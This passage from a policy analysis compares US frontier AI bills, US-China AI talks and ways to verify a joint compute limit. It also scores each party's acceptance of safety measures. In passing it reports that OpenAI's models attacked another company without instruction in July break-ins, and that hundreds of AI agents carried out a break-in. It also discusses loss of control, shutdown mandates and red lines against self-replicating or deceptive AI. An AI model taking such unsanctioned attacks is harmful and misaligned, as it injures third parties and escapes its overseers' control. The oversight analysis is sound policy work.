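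But a law would not necessarily be strict. ARI concedes that no frontier AI law or proposal so far requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. Even if Congress wrote the accord's four layers into statute, a company with inadequate controls would still comply as long as those controls worked as intended.

Companies can adopt pledges faster than governments can pass laws, which was a good reason to sign one in September. That doesn't justify opposing a law afterwards, especially since the signatories accepted that one might make sense. The first test of the accord comes on December 31. If a company has no auditor by then and the task force does nothing, the other five will see that the task force lets companies break a "morally binding" commitment without consequences.

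## The competing bills in the US Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026. It proposed making outside checks compulsory, two days after President Trump signed his executive order on voluntary testing. As a compromise, the draft would have given companies relief from state laws and given safety advocates federal duties with penalties. By December the compromise had failed, and the three leading bills all left stronger state laws in place.

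### What the June draft offered each side

The draft was 269 pages long and also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and international cooperation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Two more Republicans and two more Democrats backed it. Its rules for frontier models were based on California's. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish a safety framework, and that the draft's thresholds for catastrophic harm were nearly the same as California's.

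The bill went further than California on outside checks. According to the legal research group LawAI, CAISI would have licensed private "independent verification organizations" to regularly evaluate whether a company was doing enough to reduce risk. Neither the Illinois audit nor the White House accord includes such an evaluation. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, adds that CAISI would have decided how much risk was acceptable, with advice from national security agencies and outside experts. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have gone to court.

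Accounts of the penalty differ. Roll Call reports a maximum of $1 million per day, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports $1 million per violation. A 100-day violation could therefore have cost either $100 million or $1 million.

In return, companies would have had three years without state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use and deploy the models. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks. It also said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general would help enforce the federal version.

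The line between development and deployment is hard to draw for catastrophic risks. A model learns how to make a pathogen during training, but it endangers the public mainly after release. A state law that required a test after training and before release could count as regulating either development or deployment, and the courts might have needed much of the three years to decide which.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called pre-emption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state regulation into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said it did not do enough to justify pre-emption. Industry critics complained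 that the audits and data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of any strict requirements on companies.

The safety groups opposed the draft partly to protect laws that states might pass later, even though on frontier models it was stricter than any of the three state laws it would have replaced. California had enacted the first state law on frontier models only eight months before the draft appeared. A three-year freeze would have lasted several times as long as such laws had existed, while the models change every few months.

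### From the July bill to Trahan's revision

Obernolte and Trahan turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on July 23. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that this took seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. The bill came a week after Hugging Face announced the break-in, but its main provisions date from June, so the sponsors were not reacting to the incident. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

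The July bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and gave bigger companies more duties. A "large" developer would have to hire an auditor to certify that it follows its own framework. For "very large" developers, a licensed verifier would also assess whether the framework is good enough to reduce catastrophic risk. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank, liked this design because the bill itself contains no detailed technical standards that could become outdated. The Commerce Department would decide who can be a verifier, and would intervene only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

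Many safety advocates preferred this bill to the weaker draft that Anthropic circulated in October, but it did not give them everything they wanted. On September 16, ARI (2026) and 19 other organizations wrote to the Senate's leaders with their minimum terms for a federal law. They wanted binding safety standards set by the government rather than companies, mandatory independent evaluations, and a federal floor that leaves states free to go further. The signatories included Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, so these terms appeal beyond the usual AI safety organizations.

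Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act meets the third demand by leaving stronger state laws in place, but still has no binding federal safety standards. It also lost its Republican co-leader, Obernolte. Hashim and colleagues report that he and Trahan are still talking but that he is not formally on the new bill. The change on pre-emption may be part of the reason, since pre-emption was the main thing the June draft offered Republicans who wanted a single national rule.

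### Why the trade fell apart

Companies and safety advocates can bargain over pre-emption of state laws because they want different things from Congress. Companies would like one set of rules instead of fifty, though they can manage without a federal law. Safety advocates can accept rules that differ by state, but they want duties that most states don't impose. How much each side will concede depends on what it would get without a deal.

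Since the summer, safety advocates have had less to lose if Congress passes no bill. Illinois enacted its audit requirement on July 6, so federal pre-emption would now remove an existing law as well as block future ones. The break-ins made further state laws more likely. Pre-emption would benefit companies mainly by protecting them from future laws, because the existing frontier laws are nearly identical outside Illinois. Safety groups least want to give up the chance to pass more state laws.

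Positions on pre-emption also don't follow party lines. Trahan, a Democrat, accepted it in June. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who co-leads the SAFE AI Act, praised the bill for leaving room for "Utah and other states" to set safeguards, according to Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Republicans who care about states' rights have their own reason to oppose pre-empting state laws.

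Still, sponsors who drop pre-emption have less to offer the Republicans who want it. A narrower trade might work better than the one in June. Congress could displace only state rules on testing frontier models, and only once the federal tests are running and are at least as strict. Companies would get one testing system instead of several, and testing rules would not lapse during the switch.

### FRONTIER, SAFE and MONITOR compared

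Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a draft text on December 2. The next day Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, according to Targeted News Service. Both bills, like the revised FRONTIER Act, would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI.

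| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican sponsor | None | Maloy | None |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |
| Safety standard | No binding federal standard | Set by the government | A model needs the regulator's approval |
| Power over releases | The government can block a dangerous model | The commerce secretary can block a dangerous model | No release without approval |
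| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Pacing | No direct limits | CAISI can require limits | No direct limits |

The bills differ most on who does the testing. Government evaluators could stay independent more easily, but private organizations can pay more. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, a September post, Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas. The SAFE AI Act is closer to that idea than his own bill because it puts the evaluators inside the company and has them test a model before the company uses it internally.

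Internal testing matters because a model can do harm before its release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, and because a developer can use an unreleased model to build its successor.

The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three to address recursive self-improvement directly. CAISI could require a company to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, such as computing power. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. How strict the limits on growth and inputs are will depend on whether CAISI can reject those it considers too generous, because a company that can choose its own limits will probably choose ones it expected to meet anyway.

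The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a simpler House bill, would only have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop later models on their own. Rep. Whitesides promotes it as a response to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. The results would be useful for setting a limit later, and the bill may be easier to pass because it requires much less of companies.

### The 18-month delay

Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, though the commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing fast. In September, Anthropic's chief executive worried about a destructive swarm of AI agents within 6 to 12 months.

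Some delay is reasonable because the regulator has to write standards, hire people who can test frontier models, and arrange secure access to them. Illinois also allows about 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audits. The delay would do less harm than under the June draft because state laws would remain in force in the meantime.

But some of the duties need less preparation than others. The large developers already publish frameworks and report incidents under California law, so they could do the same for the federal government within weeks. A better version of the bill would start these two duties at once and keep the 18 months for the tests and standards that don't yet exist.

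### A dangerous model under each bill

Suppose a company has finished training a model but has not released it. An evaluator reports that the model gives serious help with developing a biological weapon, even with its safeguards on. Only the company's staff have access, and nobody knows of anyone planning an attack, so no harm is imminent.

**Under the FRONTIER Act**, the developer must first follow its own framework. If the framework rules out releasing such a model, the developer has to fix the model or hold it back. If the framework allows the release, a verifier can judge the framework inadequate, at least for a very large developer. Under the July version, the government can do little at this point, because the Commerce Department can intervene only over an imminent catastrophic risk. If Trahan's revision keeps that condition, officials would have to wait until the danger was closer,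 perhaps until after release. If it drops the condition, they could block the model now, but they would have to justify their own limit on how much help a model can give, because the law sets no binding standard.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators might well have found the problem themselves. Even without an imminent attack, the developer would have to bring the model up to the government's standard before deploying it, and the commerce secretary could block the release as unacceptably dangerous.

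During the bill's first 18 months, though, the main power available would be the emergency one, which Jacobs describes as a way to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The model in the example poses a serious danger but not an immediate one. Unless the final text defines "immediate" broadly, the strictest of the three bills could leave decisions about this model to the developer and the states during that period.

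**Under the MONITOR Act**, the developer cannot release the model until the regulator approves it. Officials can withhold approval until the developer has fixed the problem, without having to prove that a disaster is coming. Of the three bills, this one gives the public the clearest answer. But the approval requirement applies to release, so the developer might be able to keep using the model internally, where an employee could misuse it or a thief could steal it.

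The government could also act under existing law, as it did in June when it used export controls against Anthropic. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Commerce Department lifted those controls later the same month. Export controls are poorly suited to a danger inside the country, but they can take effect overnight and require no proof of imminent harm. A law that allowed intervention only in an emergency, and barred the government from using other powers, could leave it with less power than it has now.

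### The duty of care and liability

The Senate began differently, with a bill that would give developers a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating the bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would also let the government block certain unsafe models. A company could challenge the decision in federal court.

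Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps. This would make the duty stronger than the one under ordinary negligence law, where a court normally considers a company's precautions only after someone has been hurt. Before anyone outside the company had used the model in the biological weapon example, the secretary could ask what the company had done about the evaluator's report.

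Courts would find it hard to decide what counts as reasonable. American courts sometimes use a test set out by Judge Learned Hand in 1947, under which a company is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose further safety work costs $40 million and the disaster it guards against would cost $10 billion. If the work cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, it prevents $100 million in expected harm, so skipping it is careless. If it cuts the chance by only 0.2 points, it prevents $20 million, and skipping it is reasonable. Nobody can yet measure such small changes in the risk of an AI catastrophe, so a court could reach either result.

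Government standards would help a judge decide whether a company had met its duty of care, because the judge could compare what the company did with what the standard required. The duty therefore works better alongside standards than as a replacement for them.

The SAFE AI Act has a more specific liability rule, which would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The rule fits the July break-ins well, since OpenAI's models attacked another company without anyone telling them to, but it fits the biological weapon example less well, because a person would carry out that attack with the model's help.

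However a bill is drafted, liability is also limited by what a company owns. A company worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion in damage could pay at most a tenth of it. Its shareholders would bear only part of the cost, so the company would have too little reason to prevent the disaster. Liability is therefore a weak remedy for pandemics, though it is a good one for smaller harms such as break-ins.

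The Senate negotiators disagreed mainly about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats, which would leave out loss of control, the danger that had alarmed Congress in July. The negotiators also wanted to override state laws, which conflicts with what the 20 organizations demanded two days after Stan's article. On September 10, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill within a week, but the three bills that led the debate in December did not include one from Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar.

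### Narrower bills and a ban

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their systems. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the secretary of homeland security could also order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

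The penalties are much higher than in the state laws. A company without a working shutdown system could owe up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order could owe up to $20 million a day, or $600 million over 30 days. The federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. The bill has support from both parties and from safety groups, but it would apply mostly in emergencies, such as a loss of control. It would do little about a dangerous model still under its developer's control.

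Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, are sponsoring a Senate bill for a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that they asked congressional leaders for a vote in September, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, describes a milder Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. Because this measure resembles the state laws, it is one of the easier proposals for companies to accept.

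The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, at the other end, would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). This goes further than the Future of Life Institute's statement, which set conditions for lifting the prohibition.

### Why open-weight developers have more to fear

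Licensing, liability and shutdown rules would all be harder on open-weight developers than on companies that keep their models on their own servers. A regulator can withdraw approval of a closed model if new evidence appears, but released weights can't be recalled, so a careful official would demand more proof before approving an open-weight model, or refuse. The more than 50 companies that signed July's letter in favor of open-weight models could reasonably expect a licensing system to approve fewer such models.

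If someone removes an open-weight model's safeguards and the modified version attacks a company, it is unclear whether the original developer, the person who modified it, or both should be liable. Rules on modification can also cover small companies. The July FRONTIER Act's threshold counts the original training run and any later substantial modification together, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If a start-up took a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and added 2 × 10²⁵ of its own, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, enough to make the result a frontier model. The start-up might then count as a frontier developer although it did less than a fifth of the training, but its small size would exempt it from the heaviest duties.

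The AI Kill Switch Act could be the hardest bill for developers of open-weight models to comply with, because nobody can shut down copies on other people's computers. If the cybersecurity agency's rules did not exempt these models, the bill would effectively ban releasing the most powerful ones.

These worries are a better reason to write the rules carefully than to exempt open-weight models altogether. For example, the rules could free a developer from liability for changes that others make if its model had passed a test of how easily people can remove the safeguards. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, which makes a check before release more valuable, particularly if the model could help someone make a pathogen. The more difficult objection is that Chinese developers could go on publishing models that no American regulator had approved. American rules would then reduce the danger only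 to the extent that American models were more capable, or that China adopted similar rules.

### Trump, the House leadership and the midterms

President Trump dismissed the case for legislation on September 14, calling the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". A day earlier, House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signaled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. None of the autumn's proposals could therefore become law before the election.

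After their victory in November, the Democrats will choose the committee chairs from January 2027 and can bring to a vote bills that Republican leaders would have held back. All the current bills lapse when the new Congress begins, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Reintroducing them takes little time, and it gives Trahan, Schiff and the SAFE sponsors a chance to combine their texts before committees start work.

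The new majority can also investigate without the president's approval. Lieu had privately suggested that Democratic leaders set up a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House. A committee with subpoena power could demand the internal records of the July break-ins, which California's disclosure law failed to make public. It could do this in 2027, well before any federal testing system would be ready.

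Passing a law remains much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats will still need Republicans. If Trump vetoes a bill, an override takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The three leading bills have only one Republican sponsor between them, on the SAFE AI Act. A bill that keeps strong state laws in force will please most Democrats, but the sponsors may have to offer some form of pre-emption again to get enough Republican votes.

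If the SAFE AI Act became law in April 2027, most of it would take effect in October 2028, a month before the next presidential election. If it became law only under a new president, in February 2029, most of it would take effect in August 2030. The sponsors could get the less controversial parts, such as incident reporting or money for CAISI, into force much sooner by attaching them to a bill that Trump wants to sign.

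## Where the United States and China overlap

Opponents of strict American rules most often warn that America could lose its lead over China, as President Trump did when he rejected the September call to slow down. The strength of this argument depends on what China is doing about the same dangers and on whether either government could check that the other was keeping an agreement.

### Testing before release

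The most hopeful account is *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article republished in July 2026 by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a Swiss foundation that trains officials. It finds the strongest agreement on testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release. Its examples are Trump's June executive order in the United States and, in China, a framework by the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI, along with standards from TC260, the committee that drafts national cybersecurity standards.

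The article also sees agreement on three other points:

- **Dangers:** cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control.
- **Coverage:** models trained with roughly 10²⁶ operations or more.
- **Incidents:** developers should report serious ones quickly, perhaps within 72 hours.

Chinese documents support the list of dangers better than they support the claims about rules. The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia framework, first published in July 2025, covers all four dangers. It sets red lines and, below them, yellow lines that call for stronger safeguards. The GCSP article says the framework "requires" testing, but developers can choose whether to adopt it.

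TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control but is guidance rather than law. The GCSP article says TC260 has a special tier for systems near 10²⁶ operations, but it quotes no passage to support this. The revised framework grades risks mainly by a system's use, level of intelligence and scale, so a shared computing threshold is the least certain part of the overlap.

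China has a binding check before release. Since August 2023, companies offering the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. This is closer to licensing than anything in American law. But the assessment deals mostly with forbidden content, such as challenges to Communist Party rule, so a model could pass even if it were very good at designing pathogens.

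| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for catastrophic capabilities | Voluntary federal scheme, limited to hacking | Voluntary framework covering all four dangers |
| Compulsory approval before release | None | Security assessment, mainly of content |
| Incident reports required by law | State laws with narrow definitions | Cybersecurity incidents, reported by the operator of the affected network |
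| Company pledges | Six companies in September 2026 | 17 companies in December 2024 |

The 17 Chinese companies, which included Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, promised to test their models and set up safety teams. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, signed the Seoul pledge of 2024. Companies in both countries have therefore signed pledges to do safety testing, but neither government requires them to test for catastrophic capabilities before release. China could probably introduce this requirement faster, because it would only need to add tests to its existing compulsory assessment.

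### Official contacts in 2025 and 2026

The two governments had held limited talks about AI before Trump returned to office. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

| Date and place | What the two sides discussed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2025, South Korea | Xi named AI as one possible area of cooperation | Statement only |
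| May 13–15, 2026, Beijing | A government dialogue on AI | Agreement to start one, with no date |
| September 20, 2026, New York | AI risks, during trade talks | Preparation for the next summit |
| September 23–25, 2026, Washington | The dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Agreement to set up both, without published rules |
| November 19, 2026, Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails" and human control | Statements only |

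Fortune (2025) reports that in 2025 Xi mentioned AI as only one item on a list, alongside telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases.

Before the Beijing summit the following May, Singer (2026) argued in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that this dialogue could succeed where earlier ones had failed, because American models had begun finding software flaws that experts had missed for decades and Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same.

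Afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries would "set up a protocol" to keep advanced models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. China's foreign ministry confirmed on May 19 that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that China had given no time frame and the United States had made no similar announcement.

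A narrowly avoided boarding of a Chinese cargo ship may have made the September talks more urgent. Wang Zhiyuan (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, retells a CNN story from September 18. In the spring, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to assess the ship, and the resulting report wrongly described it as carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for the boarding when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. Trade negotiators discussed AI in New York two days after the story came out. Wang infers a connection from the dates, but neither government has confirmed one.

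The Washington summit produced the most agreement between the two countries. China's foreign ministry (2026), in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, lists an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with its next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. The White House described the dialogue and channel in similar terms, but Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

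Trump suggested during the visit that neither leader wanted to restrain AI development. He said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two months later, and the two sides gave different accounts of the meeting. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither agreement. In that account, Xi called for more communication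 on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

Bessent also described the promise inconsistently. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he refers at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to "major" military operations. An automatic system that shoots down a drone would break the first version but probably not the second. Without an agreed text, neither country could show that the other had broken the promise.

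### What the incident channel still lacks

A hotline is useful only if both sides know when to call. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as late as November 17, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Wang writes that the two sides also disagreed about who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, because China does not want the United States to set the definition alone.

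*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes a sensible agenda for filling these gaps. Officials would first agree on what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share, and what to do if one side fails to report. The definitions matter because they can exclude serious incidents. In the first year of California's SB 53, a break-in by hundreds of AI agents did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

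Officials had planned to discuss specifics in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue and the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece published five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri still described the next session as due in November, so it is unclear whether officials held a separate one. Abiri wants the dialogue to turn next to what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi will have another opportunity at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

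### Agreement among scientists

Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on much more than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading researchers, including Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Andrew Yao from China. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their developers.

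IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (September 2024) explains how governments could enforce such lines. Each country would have an authority that registers advanced models and receives incident reports, and an international body would coordinate these authorities. Before deploying a model above a certain capability level, a developer would have to present a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the system is safe. For the most capable models, governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training. This requirement would be a form of licensing, and it would begin earlier than under any of the leading bills in Congress.

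These statements are good evidence that experts from both countries can describe the danger and the remedy in the same words, but weak evidence of what the governments would accept, because the participants were not negotiating for their countries. Two years later, the two governments have agreed to part of the first step, a way of telling each other about incidents.

### How a joint limit could be checked

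If the United States and China agreed that nobody would train a model using more than a set number of operations, each would want proof that the other was complying. That proof would require several kinds of evidence.

| Check | What it would establish | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | How much computing power a country has | Export records for American chips sold legally |
| Data center inspection | What the chips are doing | No agreement between the two countries |
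| Shared tests | Whether a model has crossed an agreed line | Separate national tests, with an exchange of methods planned |
| Records from chips and software | How large a training run was | Early research |

Inspectors would have to count the chips quite accurately. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, might perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. If a country had a million such chips and the inspectors missed 3% of them, those 30,000 chips could exceed a limit of 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. They would need more than two and a half years to reach 10²⁷, so a higher limit would be easier to check, though it would also allow more dangerous models.

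The United States knows something about how many advanced chips China has, because American companies need licenses to sell them there. But this information is becoming less useful. Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few of the Nvidia chips they can still buy, as China tries to build its own. Chinese companies have also rented computing power in other countries, a practice the Commerce Department moved to restrict on November 16. Inspectors who visited only data centers in China could miss a Chinese company's large training run in Malaysia, for example.

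Inspection also creates a security problem, because someone who can see what a data center is computing may learn commercial or military secrets. IDAIS therefore called for research on verification that protects privacy. In principle, a chip could keep a tamper-proof record of how much computation it had done without revealing the model. IDAIS expected such checks to be built into chips only "eventually", so an agreement in the next year or two would have to rely mostly on inspectors, intelligence gathering and measurements of power consumption.

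Shared tests are the easiest place to start. Two governments can use the same method to test whether their models help with cyberattacks, and neither has to hand over its models. They would still have to trust each other's results, and some tests for biological weapons are too sensitive to share with a rival.

### Why either side might cheat

Skeptics can point to mistrust on both sides. According to Wang, three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies on September 8 of "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. Bessent says American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. On the Chinese side, Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University note that Anthropic's chief executive wants to ban fully autonomous weapons only for domestic use, and that he combines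 his safety proposals with tighter chip controls and a coalition of democracies. A Chinese official could see a joint slowdown as a way to keep China in second place.

A slowdown would also affect the two countries differently. If both stopped training larger models for two years, China could use the time to improve its chips and would be in a stronger position when training resumed, which would give the United States a reason to refuse. If the agreement also stopped China from catching up on chips, China would have little reason to sign.

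The payoffs from the earlier example of two companies can show how reliable inspections would have to be. Each country gets 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race, and a country that races while the other slows gets 4. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating country with probability *p*, and both countries race if it is caught. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 4 − 2*p*, on average. This is less than 3 if *p* is above one half, so inspectors could miss almost half of all cheating and still deter it.

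But if a government believes that "whoever wins AI wins", as Trump put it, the prize for cheating might be worth 10 instead of 4. Cheating would then be worthwhile unless the chance of getting caught was above 87.5%. No existing inspection system could be relied on to catch cheating that often. So the skeptics of a long joint slowdown have the better argument for now. That could change if verification improved, or if a serious accident persuaded both governments that winning the race was worth less than they had thought.

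### Measures that need no agreement with China

The skeptics' argument is much weaker against measures that protect a country even if its rival does nothing. An American model that helps an amateur make a pathogen endangers Americans whether or not China tests its own models.

Testing takes time, but delays before release do not have to add up. If every American model is released 30 days later while its developer keeps working on the next one, American products will always be 30 days later than they would have been. Under a limit on development, each delay adds to the previous one and further reduces the American lead.

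| Measure | Value if the other country does nothing |
|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | High, with almost no loss of speed |
| Testing and audits before release | High, for a fixed delay at most |
| Protecting unreleased models from theft | Very high, since a rival is one of the likely thieves |
| Human review of military decisions | High, because it catches a country's own mistakes |
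| Liability, blocking authority and licensing | Considerable for models at home, but foreign models remain available |
| Limits on open-weight models | Low if people can download an equally capable foreign model |
| Incident channel | Low, because each side depends on the other's warnings |
| Pacing | Limited to what the country can afford from its lead |
| Ban on superintelligence | Low, unless other countries join and inspectors can check |

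Human review of military decisions is unusual because the two leaders discussed it as something to agree on, yet a country can benefit from it without an agreement. In the cargo ship case, the United States avoided a confrontation with China because an analyst reread the report, which required no promise from China.

The high-value measures also help governments prepare for an agreement. A government that has tested its own models for a few years will have staff who know how to test models and results it can compare with another country's. It will also know what it is asking for when it proposes a joint limit.

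None of this stops a dangerous Chinese model from reaching American users, but early access to American models can reduce the damage. Operators of critical infrastructure can use that access to find and repair flaws in their systems before a Chinese model with the same hacking ability appears.

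## Which measures each party has accepted so far

Most measures that protect a country regardless of its rivals' actions require only domestic agreement. The table below scores each party's positions from 0 to 3, where 0 means no acceptance, 1 means stated support, 2 means a signed pledge and 3 means an enforceable duty.

### The scores

Each cell shows the highest level a party had reached by early December 2026. For developers, the cell gives the level of the most willing company, followed by the main holdout. Congress gets a 1 if a bill has both Republican and Democratic sponsors, and would get a 3 for passing one. Voters get a 1, their maximum score, if a sound poll found majority support. An asterisk marks a judgement that a careful reader could dispute.

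| Measure | Frontier developers | US executive | Congress | State legislatures | EU | China | US voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 3; Meta lower | 1* | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Incident reporting | 3; Meta lower | 1* | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2* | 0 |
| Whistleblower protection | 3; Meta lower | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent evaluation | 3; Meta 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3* | 1* | 1 |
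| Liability | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1* | 3* | 0 | 0 |
| Blocking authority | 1*; OpenAI 0 | 1* | 1 | 1* | 3 | 3* | 1 |
| Licensing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3* | 0 |
| Pacing | 1*; Microsoft 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Prohibition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0* |

A 0 can mean that a party has taken no position on a measure, as well as that it has rejected it. Trump's June order expressly disclaimed licensing, but the administration has said little about whistleblowers at AI companies. Voters get a 0 on incident reporting, whistleblowers and liability because there is no sound poll on them. A majority might well support all three. The voters' 0 on prohibition is harder to defend, since 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, but far fewer chose a ban when a pollster offered strict standards as an alternative.

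China scores 3 on blocking and licensing because its compulsory security assessment can keep a model off the market. The assessment deals mostly with forbidden content, but the power to refuse a model can be used for any purpose, so it counts in full. The same assessment earns China only 1 for independent evaluation because it mostly doesn't test for catastrophic risks.

State legislatures score 1 on liability and blocking because California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Europe scores 3 on liability because its general product liability directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, covers software. Its 3 on evaluation is based on the code of practice, which Meta did not sign, so the score is less accurate for Meta than for the companies that did.

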